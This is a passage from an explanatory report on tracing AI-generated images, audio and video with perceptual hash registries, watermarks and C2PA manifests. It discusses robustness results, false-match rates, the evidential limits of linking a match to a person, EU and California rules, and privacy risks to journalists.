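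The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each pair separately, so an operator who certified a million pairs could have about a thousand invalid certificates. This is easy to fix, because requiring an error rate of one in a billion would lower the ceiling only to about 0.26.

### Results against real attacks

Sun and colleagues tested 300 image pairs per hash at each attack size. Averaged over all sizes, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on the unprotected hashes, 43.8 percent with the noisy comparisons alone and 11.8 percent with both parts of DualShield. The corresponding black-box rates were 20.6, 18.0 and 1.3 percent. Excluding the hash that matches everything, the white-box rate with both parts was 13.5 percent.

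Most of the remaining white-box successes came at the largest attack size, which badly damaged the pictures. At the smallest size, which still leaves visible marks, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. For most hashes, none of the 300 attempts at that size succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.2 percent.

| Hash with DualShield | White-box evasion at the small, middle and large sizes | Missed after a light crop, before and after adding DualShield | Missed after a 2-degree rotation, before and after |
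|---|---|---|---|
| HybridHash | 0%, 0%, 3.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 1.4% |
| SSCD | 0%, 0%, 10.0% | 2.0%, 79.3% | 1.3%, 69.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0%, 0.3%, 35.7% | 0.7%, 12.2% | 0%, 3.5% |
| DinoHash | 0%, 2.7%, 39.3% | 1.3%, 6.4% | 2.0%, 11.9% |
| NeuralHash | 0%, 1.7%, 60.0% | 0%, 26.7% | 0%, 14.2% |
| SimDINO | 0.7%, 32.0%, 98.3% | 0.7%, 22.9% | 0%, 18.8% |

The crop kept 90 percent of each side. SSCD's main advantage in a registry is its tolerance of reframing, and DualShield removed most of that tolerance. Someone could evade the protected SSCD by trimming the picture, and many ordinary reposters would do so by accident. DinoHash and HybridHash kept far more of their tolerance.

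The white-box attacker knew about the defence, but the published description includes no attack that accounts for the random noise when choosing its changes. Such an attack might succeed more often.

The evidence on false matches is also thin. The 2,000 unrelated pairs can't rule out a per-pair rate of 0.18 percent. At that rate, each search of a registry with a million entries would return about 1,800 false matches. The pairs also came from only 100 photographs, so they weren't independent. HybridHash, which looks best in the table, went from one false match to six, or 0.3 percent.

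Sun and colleagues didn't test deliberate collisions, but their theorem covers such collisions in principle because it protects a "no match" decision as well as a "match". However, the radius it guarantees would be just as small, and a registry would need a proof for every entry a forger might target.

### Using DualShield in a registry

The tests started with the registered picture to compare with the upload already identified. A registry has to find that picture among millions. If it does so with an ordinary search of stored hashes, an attacker who evades the search avoids the noisy comparisons.

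Certifying a pair is also slow. It takes 5,100 comparisons, or 10,200 hashes, which would take about 37 seconds on a graphics processor at the 3.6 milliseconds per image that the benchmark measured for DinoHash. A majority decision from 100 comparisons would take under a second. Both methods add noise to the registered picture itself, so a registry that keeps only hashes can't use them unless it stores many noisy hashes of each picture.

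Adjusting the picture before release is easier to adopt. A generator controls each output until delivery, so its software can make the adjustment once and register the result, leaving no unadjusted copy in circulation for an attacker to use. A photo archive or news agency can't do this for pictures that are already public, and a developer can't enforce it for an open-weight model. Sun and colleagues didn't test the adjustment without the noisy comparisons, so nobody knows how much an operator would gain from the adjustment alone.

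Customers might notice the adjustment. Sun and colleagues call it imperceptible, but Stable Diffusion images adjusted for DinoHash had an average SSIM similarity score of 0.72, not far above the 0.62 after their mildest attack. Adjusting for the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash altered images much less, with a score of 0.93. An operator can limit the adjustment further, but this reduces protection.

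The adjustment takes 200 rounds of optimisation per picture, each with at least 16 hash calculations. For DinoHash, that is at least 11 seconds of processor time per picture, so a service that makes a million pictures a day would need more than 130 graphics processors for this step alone. The service could adjust only higher-risk pictures, such as realistic images of public figures.

Watermarking an image changes its pixels again. The watermark could reduce the margin that the adjustment created, or the adjustment could damage the watermark, so an operator should test the two together on the finished file.

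## Combining the registry with watermarks and signed metadata

A generator that registers a picture can also watermark it and attach a signed manifest, so one method may still work when another fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, for example, that most upload paths strip the manifest. Whoever checks a file can combine the three methods to find more copies or to flag fewer files by mistake, but a rule that improves one usually worsens the other.

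### How C2PA recovers a stripped manifest

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification ties a manifest to its file with a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that stops matching if anyone changes the file's content. The signer can also add soft bindings, which are watermarks or fingerprints.

When a service signs a picture, its software writes the soft binding into the manifest as a signed statement. The statement contains the algorithm's name, the value it produced and, optionally, the part of the content it covers. The service also keeps a copy of the manifest in a repository. If a platform later strips the manifest, a verifier can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint and send the value to the repository through C2PA's common lookup interface. The repository returns the manifest linked to that value, and the verifier checks the manifest's signature and compares the hard binding with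 the file.

The last comparison succeeds only for an exact copy. If someone has recompressed the picture, the verifier has a genuine manifest for an earlier version, and only the soft binding connects that version to the file being checked.

C2PA forbids using a soft binding, such as a fingerprint, as a hard binding. The earlier tests showed that a fingerprint can match a doctored copy or an unrelated picture, which would then be given the original's credentials.

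Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks on C2PA's approved list of 16 September 2026, in addition to the nine fingerprints mentioned earlier. The specification recommends but does not require that a soft binding use a listed algorithm, and it sets no minimum for robustness or accuracy.

If a file has lost the manifest that named its watermarking algorithm, a verifier may have to try many detectors. If it ran 44, each with a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, about 36 percent of unmarked files would trigger at least one.

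### How many more copies the combination finds

Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked the registered items from their fingerprint tests, using one openly licensed watermark for each medium. They then altered the marked items as before and recorded whether the watermark, the fingerprint or both succeeded on each copy.

| Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | Both | Either |
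|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| Images: TrustMark and the ISC21 winner | 62% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| Images: TrustMark and PDQ | 62% | 49% | 47% | 64% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 21% | 71% |
| Video: Video Seal and TMK+PDQF | 92% | 64% | 64% | 92% |

At least one of TrustMark and DINOv2-S succeeded on 69 percent of the images. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 85 percent, but many alterations defeat both. DINOv2-S recovered only about one in six of the copies that TrustMark missed, mostly pictures with padding, a meme caption, a slight rotation or a skew. TrustMark did better on pictures with added noise, emoji or text, and on simulated photographs of a screen. Both failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and pictures pasted onto others.

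A different watermark might fill some of these gaps. In a separate test on 85 images, about 60 percent of TrustMark's bits were correct after the images were cropped to 70 percent of their width and height, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After a crop to half the width and height, the figure was 83 percent for PixelSeal and 96 percent for WAM, which looks for a mark in each part of the picture.

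A watermark that keeps most of its bits may still fail to identify a registry entry. After ordinary JPEG compression, a faint setting of PixelSeal kept 98.8 percent of its bits on average, but all 256 were correct in only 32 percent of images. That accuracy is enough for a verifier who already knows which message, or payload, to expect. A verifier who must read an unknown identifier needs every bit, a stronger mark, or an error-correcting code, which adds check bits for repairing a damaged message. TrustMark has such a code and recovered its payload from every image in the same test.

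For audio, most of the correct matches came from the fingerprint. The AudioSeal watermark helped mainly with telephone filtering and loud background music. Its 16-bit key has only 65,536 possible values, so in a registry of a million tracks, about 15 would share each key. Two of the 200 test tracks shared one.

The video watermark survived the crops, flips, rotations and insertions that break video fingerprints, and the fingerprints caught only a few screen recordings that the watermark missed. But Video Seal's 92 percent comes from an easier task than searching a registry. The researchers checked whether at least 167 of the 256 decoded bits matched the key they knew the clip carried. They didn't test whether the bits could identify that clip among all the registered ones.

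If the bits decoded from an unrelated clip behave like coin tosses, they pass this test for any given key about six times in ten million. A search of ten million keys would therefore return about six false matches. Requiring 176 matching bits would reduce that to about 0.01 per search but also reject some genuine copies.

The "either" figures count a copy as found when one method gives the right answer, even if the other points to a different entry and a real verifier would have to choose between them. They also leave out false matches. For both reasons, they don't measure the accuracy of a working system.

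### False positives from the watermark

A watermark decoder produces bits from any picture, marked or not. TrustMark's software reports a watermark whenever its error-correcting code can repair those bits into a valid message, which is sometimes possible even with random bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark's four variants on 85 unmarked images, each in its original form and after three mild edits. Depending on the variant, 5.9 to 15.3 percent of the images produced at least one false detection.

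The false alarms disappeared when the researchers required at least 74 of the 100 decoded bits to match the expected payload. If the bits decoded from an unmarked image are as random as coin tosses, such an image passes this test less than once in a million attempts. The observed bit counts fit that assumption well, but the 85 images alone show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 4.2 percent.

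A verifier without a manifest doesn't know which payload to expect, but can look up the decoded one in the registry. TrustMark's payload has 61 bits, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values. If falsely decoded payloads were spread evenly over these values, the chance of one matching any of ten million registry entries would be about four in a trillion. A 16-bit key offers no such protection, because a large registry would use nearly every value. AudioSeal instead depends on its detector, which fired on only one of 8,400 altered copies of unregistered tracks.

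An operator who skips the lookup loses most of the benefit of combining the methods. On altered copies of unregistered, unmarked images, TrustMark returned a valid message 2.71 percent of the time, and DINOv2-S at the strict threshold returned a false match 0.67 percent of the time. Accepting either signal could therefore raise the false positive rate from 0.67 to 3.4 percent, while increasing detection by eight percentage points.

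Requiring both a fingerprint match and a watermark can remove most false matches, but it also loses some correct ones. In the earlier example, a platform received 600,000 correct and 99,000 false fingerprint matches a day. If it acted only on matches that also carried a watermark, and the rates for DINOv2-S and TrustMark applied, it would keep about 541,000 of the correct matches and 2,700 of the false ones. The share of correct matches would rise from 86 to 99.5 percent. This works only if the generator watermarks everything it registers and the falsely matched pictures carry no watermark.

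Requiring both also helps against forged watermarks, which, like deliberate collisions, can cause false attribution. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors should report forgeries as well as reject them, because a watermark's owner can't investigate attempts it doesn't know about.

A registry can provide a similar warning. If a watermark leads to an entry, the verifier can compare the file's fingerprint with the entry's, and a clear mismatch suggests a forgery or a decoding error. Young and colleagues also recommend using fingerprints to cross-check watermarks. At the strict threshold, DINOv2-S failed to confirm about 11 percent of the copies that TrustMark had correctly identified, so a mismatch isn't proof of forgery. But this check requires one comparison instead of millions, so the operator can use a much looser threshold and wrongly reject fewer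 genuine copies.

### Two views of fingerprinting

Researchers broadly agree that a watermark should back up a manifest, but they give fingerprints very different roles. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) treats manifests, watermarks and fingerprints as the three pillars of durable provenance. The argument for including fingerprints is that a registry can still recognise a picture that has lost its manifest and watermark, or never had either. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, because the verifier computes it from the content.

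Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, conclude that fingerprinting can't support high-confidence validation. Their reasons include the collisions and attacks that led them to recommend human review, the cost of maintaining the database, and the risk that its operator can't convert it when a better hash appears. They see fingerprints as useful for manual forensics, tracing leaks, finding known harmful content and comparing versions of a file.

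To rank the methods, they assumed that a secure cloud service had generated and signed a picture, applied all three methods to it, and linked the watermark and fingerprint databases to the service's stored manifests. They then listed 60 combinations of results that edits, attacks or errors could produce. The twenty that give high confidence all fall under the first two rows below.

| What the verifier finds | Confidence |
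|---|---|
| A valid attached manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match the file | Low |
| Only a fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest | Lowest |
| No usable signal | Provenance "cannot be asserted" |

"High confidence" here means that the file is an exact copy of what the signer signed. Fingerprints and watermarks exist largely to find altered copies, but no altered copy can qualify, whichever method finds it. Nearly all of the 69 percent in the image test would therefore rank as low or lowest.

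The two positions therefore differ mainly in intended use. Collomosse and Parsons want a way to recover a lost record, while Young and colleagues want a result that a website can show the public without human review. A fingerprint can be suitable for the first use but not the second. There is little doubt about the facts behind the objections, since the benchmark also found collisions, near-copies and successful attacks. The objection about cost applies far more to video, or to a registry that keeps thumbnails, than to short image codes.

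One part of Microsoft's ranking is hard to justify. If the watermark service is unavailable and a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file, the table still gives the result the lowest confidence and calls for human review. But the cryptographic match shows that the file is an exact copy. The fingerprint only helped find the manifest, so its weaknesses don't affect that conclusion.

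The ranking also doesn't estimate how often each combination occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the last row until more companies adopt C2PA. They also expect that sophisticated attackers, such as those working for governments, could defeat all three methods.

### When a valid manifest leaves something out

Young and colleagues would check the manifest first, then the watermark, then the fingerprint, and would stop if the manifest was valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier who stops there can miss that AI made the picture. A valid signature proves who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the manifest is complete, and C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture.

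The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, watermarked them with PixelSeal, and signed each one with two manifests, one disclosing the AI origin and the other mentioning only an ordinary edit. Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The public Content Credentials Verify website described an image with the first manifest as AI-generated and the same image with the second as human-edited. It also warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had used their own certificate. A certificate from a trusted program would remove that warning.

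They then tested a rule that flags any file with both an AI watermark and a valid manifest that lacks an AI disclosure. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

That perfect score came under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the watermark's payload, and every altered image kept at least 90 percent of its bits, well above the 75 percent the rule required. A weaker watermark might not survive, leaving the misleading manifest as the only signal. The test also included no genuine signed photographs, for which a false alarm would do the most harm. If the rule relied on a detector that fires on 2.7 percent of unmarked pictures, it would wrongly flag about 27 of every 1,000 genuine signed photographs.

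None of the 16 combinations on Microsoft's list of 60 that begin with a valid attached manifest includes a watermark that leads to a manifest for a different version of the file. Young and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, but a verifier who followed their order would stop before finding this conflict.

### An order of checks

A verifier can keep Microsoft's order and add the joint check that Nemecek and colleagues propose:

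1. Check the attached manifest's signature, signer and cryptographic hash. If all three pass, the file is the one the signer signed, though the signer's statements may still be false or incomplete.
2. Look for a watermark even if the manifest is valid. Accept it only if its payload agrees with an expected value or belongs to a registry entry.
3. If the watermark leads to a stored manifest, compare that manifest's cryptographic hash with the file. A match restores the record of an exact copy, while a mismatch means that the file is at best an altered version.
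4. Compare the file's fingerprint with the entry that the watermark identified, using a threshold set for a single comparison.
5. If neither the manifest nor the watermark leads to a record, search the whole registry by fingerprint at the strict threshold. Check any stored manifest's cryptographic hash, and if it doesn't match, pass the result to a reviewer as a candidate.
6. If nothing turns up, report only that the search found no record.

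Signals that disagree show that something needs explaining, but not which signal is wrong.

| Conflict | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest doesn't mention AI, but the file has an AI watermark | An editing program signed an AI picture without looking for a watermark, an AI tool retouched a real photograph, or someone hid the origin or forged the watermark | Give no verdict yet. Retrieve the record behind the watermark and compare the pictures |
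| The attached manifest fails its hash check, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that passes | Someone replaced the manifest | Use the stored manifest, which Microsoft's ranking treats as high confidence |
| The watermark leads to an entry that doesn't resemble the file | Heavy editing, a decoding error or a forged watermark | Withhold the attribution and tell the watermark's owner |
| The fingerprint matches an entry from a generator that marks everything, but the file has no watermark | Editing or an attacker removed the watermark, the match is false, or the file is the untouched original of an AI-edited photograph | Have a person compare the file with the registered picture |
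| The watermark and the fingerprint lead to different entries | The registry holds near-identical variants, or one signal is wrong | Name the system only if both entries agree on it and a comparison supports them, and don't name an account |

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a fingerprint match is false. In the benchmark, TrustMark's key was unreadable in about one in ten of the altered copies that DINOv2-S correctly identified. The ISC21 winner tolerates more editing, and about one in five of its correct matches had no readable key.

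To prevent some conflicts, Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. An editing program would then detect that a picture came from a generator while the person editing it was still there to explain it. However, the program would need access to the detectors, and Young and colleagues note that companies have a security reason to keep watermarking methods private. The program would also need to check the watermark's payload, or it would sign false AI disclosures for some genuine photographs.

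## Deciding what a match may be used for

A platform that has checked a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint still has to decide what to do about the result. Sending a falsely matched picture to a moderator wastes a few seconds of work, but giving the user's name to the police could lead to that person losing a job or their freedom. The platform should therefore require more confirmation as the possible harm grows, and should know which facts a hash match can establish.

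### From a file to a person

Suppose a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe spreads online. To hold its maker responsible, an investigator has to connect the circulating copy to a registered output, the output to an AI system, the system to an account, and the account to a person, then show that the person meant to deceive.

| Link | What a hash match contributes | What else an investigator needs |
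|---|---|---|
| File to registered output | Direct evidence, with an error rate the operator can measure | The registered picture, for comparison |
| Output to AI system | Whatever the entry records | Assurance that the entry is honest, and a note of whether the system generated or edited the picture |
| AI system to account | A pointer to the right part of the logs | A generation log that ties the output to an account |
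| Account to person | Nothing | Login and payment records, or evidence from the person's devices |
| Person to intent | Nothing | The prompt, messages, and how the person used the picture |

The published designs cannot identify an account without a separate log. The encrypted registry of Singhi and colleagues returns only a yes or no, and the one by Mohit and colleagues stores a platform name and a timestamp.

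Even with a log, an altered copy may lead to the wrong user, because people who reuse a popular prompt can get nearly identical pictures. The investigator should compare the copy with every entry within the threshold, not just the closest. Also logging a cryptographic hash of each delivered file removes most of this ambiguity for exact copies.

Tracing a picture to an account may not identify the person who made it, because families and offices share accounts and thieves steal them. Many AI services also run on another company's model, so the account in the model developer's log may belong to an app with thousands of users. Only the app's own records could then show which user made the picture.

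A hash match is weakest as evidence of intent. The mayor's picture may have begun as an obvious joke that a stranger later posted with a false caption. The registry records the picture's creation, but not who posted it or why.

An accusation based on a match can go wrong at several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 percent of reported matches are correct, that a correct match leads to the right account 95 percent of the time, and that the account's owner made the picture in 90 percent of those cases. The probability that all three steps are right is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84 percent, so roughly one accusation in six would name the wrong person. Eliminating false matches would raise that probability only to about 86 percent.

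### Five uses, ranked by the harm of an error

The confirmation levels proposed below are based on the error rates and attacks already described, not on a law or technical standard.

| Use of the match | What a wrong match does | Confirmation needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an internal inquiry | Wastes staff time | None | None, but staff should record false alarms |
| Finding a lost manifest | Shows one person's credentials beside another's picture | The manifest's cryptographic hash, or a person's comparison if that hash fails | A way for the creator or the poster to have the link removed |
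| Labelling a post | Casts doubt on genuine media | Comparison with the stored output, and a record of whether the system generated or edited it | Notice to the poster and quick review by a person |
| Sanctioning an account | Takes away someone's audience or income | A log or other evidence that ties the account to the conduct, and human review of the rule broken | Written reasons, a different reviewer, and reversal of every resulting penalty |
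| Naming a user to the police or a court | Exposes the wrong person to a search, arrest or lawsuit | A preserved copy of the output, the generation log, a second signal if one exists, and an examiner from outside the company | A challenge before a judge, with access to the pictures and the measured error rates |

For internal inquiries, an operator can use a looser threshold than for anything the public sees, since extra false matches only take up staff time. Staff should compare the two pictures before they open any account record, because otherwise a chance match would lead them to read a stranger's history.

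Labelling is harder to organise because of its scale. In the earlier illustration, a platform with a false-match rate of 0.01 percent still received about 610,000 matches a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, checking them would take about 635 eight-hour shifts a day. Software would have to make most comparisons and pass people only the unclear cases and the posts that are spreading fast.

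Before penalising an account, a platform needs evidence that the user broke a rule, as well as evidence that the picture is AI-generated. Posting an AI-generated picture is usually allowed, and a match can't show that the poster used it to defraud anyone. Several matches can also look like a pattern when they come from one faulty registry entry. Someone who posts the same photograph three times may then receive three penalties, so the platform should count matches to the same entry once.

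Meta has already penalised users based on such matches, as in the case of the Colombian police cartoon. It did not need to trace anyone in that case, because it penalised the account that posted the cartoon. An AI developer that suspends whoever generated a picture also depends on its logs to identify that user.

Courts have also considered hash matches, though the best-known American cases involve databases of known child abuse images. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft's PhotoDNA matched a user's uploads, and a detective opened the files without a warrant. The Fifth Circuit allowed this because the match had already identified the files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched images attached to a user's email, and an investigator opened them without a warrant although nobody at Google had viewed them. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth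 Amendment because looking at the images gave the government information beyond the match itself.

The two rulings disagree about whether a match can replace looking at a picture. An AI company that has an employee compare the pictures before reporting a user gets better evidence, and under the reasoning in *Wilson* it may also spare prosecutors a dispute. Neither case tested whether a match can link a copy on one company's platform to an account at another, as an AI registry would usually have to do. In both cases, the services held the suspect files and the accounts containing them, and having the images was itself a crime.

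### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI outputs that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

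Providers that sign the voluntary code of practice are presumed to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), while those that choose another approach have to show that it is equivalent. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still judge whether a provider has met the law (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

The code's treatment of registries became weaker over three versions.

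| Version | Fingerprinting or logging | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2025 | Signatories "will establish and maintain" it | "Where necessary" to address deficiencies in metadata and watermarks |
| Second draft, March 2026 | Signatories "may" use it as an optional supplement | Where appropriate to address such deficiencies, considering privacy, security, scale and cost |
| Final code, June 2026 | Signatories "may" use it, but it is not sufficient alone | Where appropriate, considering privacy, security, scale and cost |

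The first version (European Commission, 2025) listed perceptual hashing as an option for visual content. The condition it set would have been easy to meet, since watermarks fail on many altered copies.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made elements of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the Act's obligations, but they don't say whether they made fingerprinting optional for that reason. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) lists optional fingerprinting among the changes in a draft meant to give signatories more flexibility and reduce their compliance burden.

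A provider may still find a registry useful for compliance. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires marking and detection together to withstand screenshots, crops, rotation and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. It allows fingerprinting as a supplementary way to meet those requirements, but signatories must generally use signed metadata and a watermark first. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes plans to watermark generated text and add signed metadata to files that support it.

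A signatory that runs a registry may record only output data and must protect journalists' sources. It must also let users see its logging policies and control what it logs and how long it keeps the data. It must delete logs containing outputs once they have served their purpose. The code creates no general duty to keep prompts, so the best evidence of a user's intent may not exist.

Taken literally, user control would defeat much of the purpose of tracing, because someone running a fraud could switch off logging. The registry would then mostly hold outputs from people who had no reason to avoid being traced. A provider might instead register a hash of every output and let users control only the link to their account. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the code, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the code doesn't explain in detail how fingerprinting and logging should work.

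The code also leaves unclear whether signatories must open their registries to the public. Signatories must offer a detection mechanism for each marking technique they use, and the code lists fingerprinting as one such technique. But the glossary defines detection mechanisms as tools that detect watermarks or verify signed metadata. Under that definition, a company could keep its registry private as long as it gave the public tools for watermarks and metadata.

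If a company includes registry lookups in its public tool, the tool must show which technique produced each answer, as far as is technically feasible, so users can tell a fingerprint match from a verified signature. Users must also be able to download a digitally signed result containing a hash of the submitted file, an identifier for the tool and the time. In a dispute, this receipt would show that a particular tool gave a particular answer about a particular file, but not that the answer was right.

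Other rules make a registry harder to defend. Signatories must give regulators, police, the media, researchers and civil society groups free access with no limit on the number of requests, so an attacker who took over one of those accounts could probe the registry as often as they liked. The provider must also delete submitted files immediately after checking them. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse, so it could notice a burst of requests but would struggle to show that they all concerned the same picture.

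### What California requires

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* took effect in August 2026. It originally required AI companies with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that let people check whether the company's system had created or altered an image, video or recording. The tool also had to report any system provenance data it found in the content.

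*AB 853*, a 2025 amendment by the California Legislature, left little room for registries. It defined provenance data as data embedded in the content or included in its metadata, whereas a registry keeps its hashes in a separate database. System provenance data also had to be information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. A company could arguably have used a registry to decide whether its system had made a picture, but the report the law required concerned data in the file and excluded the user's identity.

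The state changed the law again on 30 September 2026 by enacting SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers any publicly accessible generative AI system in the state.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) described SB 1000 in August, before its enactment, as also replacing the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" subject to stronger privacy limits. A California State Assembly analysis, also written before enactment, uses the same name. The change suggests a tool that checks the disclosures a company has attached to its content and does not need to recognise past outputs.

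The bill's revised definition of provenance data could still help registries that use C2PA. The Assembly's analysis describes provenance data as information about a file's origin and modification history in a format compatible with widely adopted specifications. That description doesn't require the information to be inside the file, so a signed manifest recovered from a repository through a fingerprint search might qualify. A bare hash beside a company name probably would not, though both answers depend on the enacted wording.

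Social media platforms have no clear duty to search registries either. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data embedded in or attached to the content they distribute. A platform could do this by reading manifests and watermarks, without computing a perceptual hash.

Both sets of rules focus on what AI companies must mark and which tools they must provide, so they offer little guidance on how much evidence justifies action against a user. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, restrict its visibility or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also run a complaints process that doesn't rely solely on automation. An AI label that leaves a post fully visible may fall outside these protections, even though the label can discredit genuine evidence. Platforms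 that label posts should therefore offer an appeal even where the law doesn't require one.

### The case for tracing AI media

*Generative AI Models Should Include Detection Mechanisms as a Condition for Public Release* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a model's output before releasing the model, and that the public should be able to use the detector. Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the EU code's rules on marking.

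The developer is well placed to bear this burden because it handles every output of its hosted service when it is created. Anyone who checks a picture later has only the file, which may have been cropped and compressed several times. Registry designers add that a stored record survives even if someone strips the file's metadata.

Knott and colleagues ask whether a particular model produced an item. Answering that requires only linking the file to an output and the output to a system, so nobody's name is needed. A registry can be used this way to hold companies accountable for what their products release. Tracing individual users is a separate aim that also requires account logs, and adding those logs creates most of the privacy risk.

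Hash matches are weak evidence when someone is trying to fool the system, so they are much better suited to finding candidates for review than to triggering automatic action. Evasion lets guilty users escape, and a forged match can implicate an innocent user only if nobody compares the pictures. Comparing them doesn't expose faulty registry entries or AI-edited photographs, so a sanction still needs evidence from outside the registry.

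Partial coverage raises a question of fairness because tracing reaches only people who use participating services, even though a confirmed match is no less reliable. A careful propagandist can avoid leaving a record by running an open-weight model at home, while a teenager who makes a cruel picture with a popular app leaves one. Supporters can fairly reply that many people who cause harm are not careful, and that a record can still help their victims. But an operator can't treat the people it traces as a representative sample of those who misuse AI.

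### Surveillance and exposed sources

The privacy objection is the hardest to answer with better engineering. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) draws on a report about signed metadata by WITNESS, a human rights group. In the report's main scenario, a documentary filmmaker records a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. Because of a setting she has never opened, her editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports, so the clip's metadata includes her name.

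WITNESS also warns that a government could require people to attach their identity to content before publishing it, without changing the C2PA specification. A regulator who mandated the standard without understanding it could accidentally cause a similar result. People who check files are also at risk, because verification can record what they looked at. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and wants governments and companies to counter these dangers.

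Compared with signed metadata, a hash registry reduces the risk in some ways and increases it in others. The filmmaker's clip would enter an AI company's registry only if she used that company's tools on it, and the entry need not contain a name. But while she could strip the metadata from her file if she knew about it, she could not remove an entry from a company's database, and a later copy of the clip could still match that entry.

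Suppose a reporter uses an AI editor to blur a source's face in a photograph, and the service registers the result. After publication, an official looking for the source could submit the picture and order the company to disclose the matching account. The match would be correct and no attacker would be involved, so an appeal against false matches would not protect the reporter.

The EU code requires respect for source protection, limits logs to output data, and requires deletion after use. California's earlier definition of system provenance data excluded information linked to a user. These rules help against careless companies but are weaker against a government that can change them or order a company to keep its logs. The shared decryption that Singhi and colleagues propose could make secret access harder if the key holders are independent enough to refuse.

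Deleting the account link is more dependable, since a company can't disclose what it no longer has. An operator could keep the hash and the system's name for years but erase the link to an account after a short, published period. A match after that could still support a label or recover a manifest but could no longer lead to a user. Investigators would lose some cases in which a fake surfaced late, though the operator could preserve particular records if it received a valid legal request in time. The operator would also have to delete any other log that could restore the link, including delivery records with exact times.
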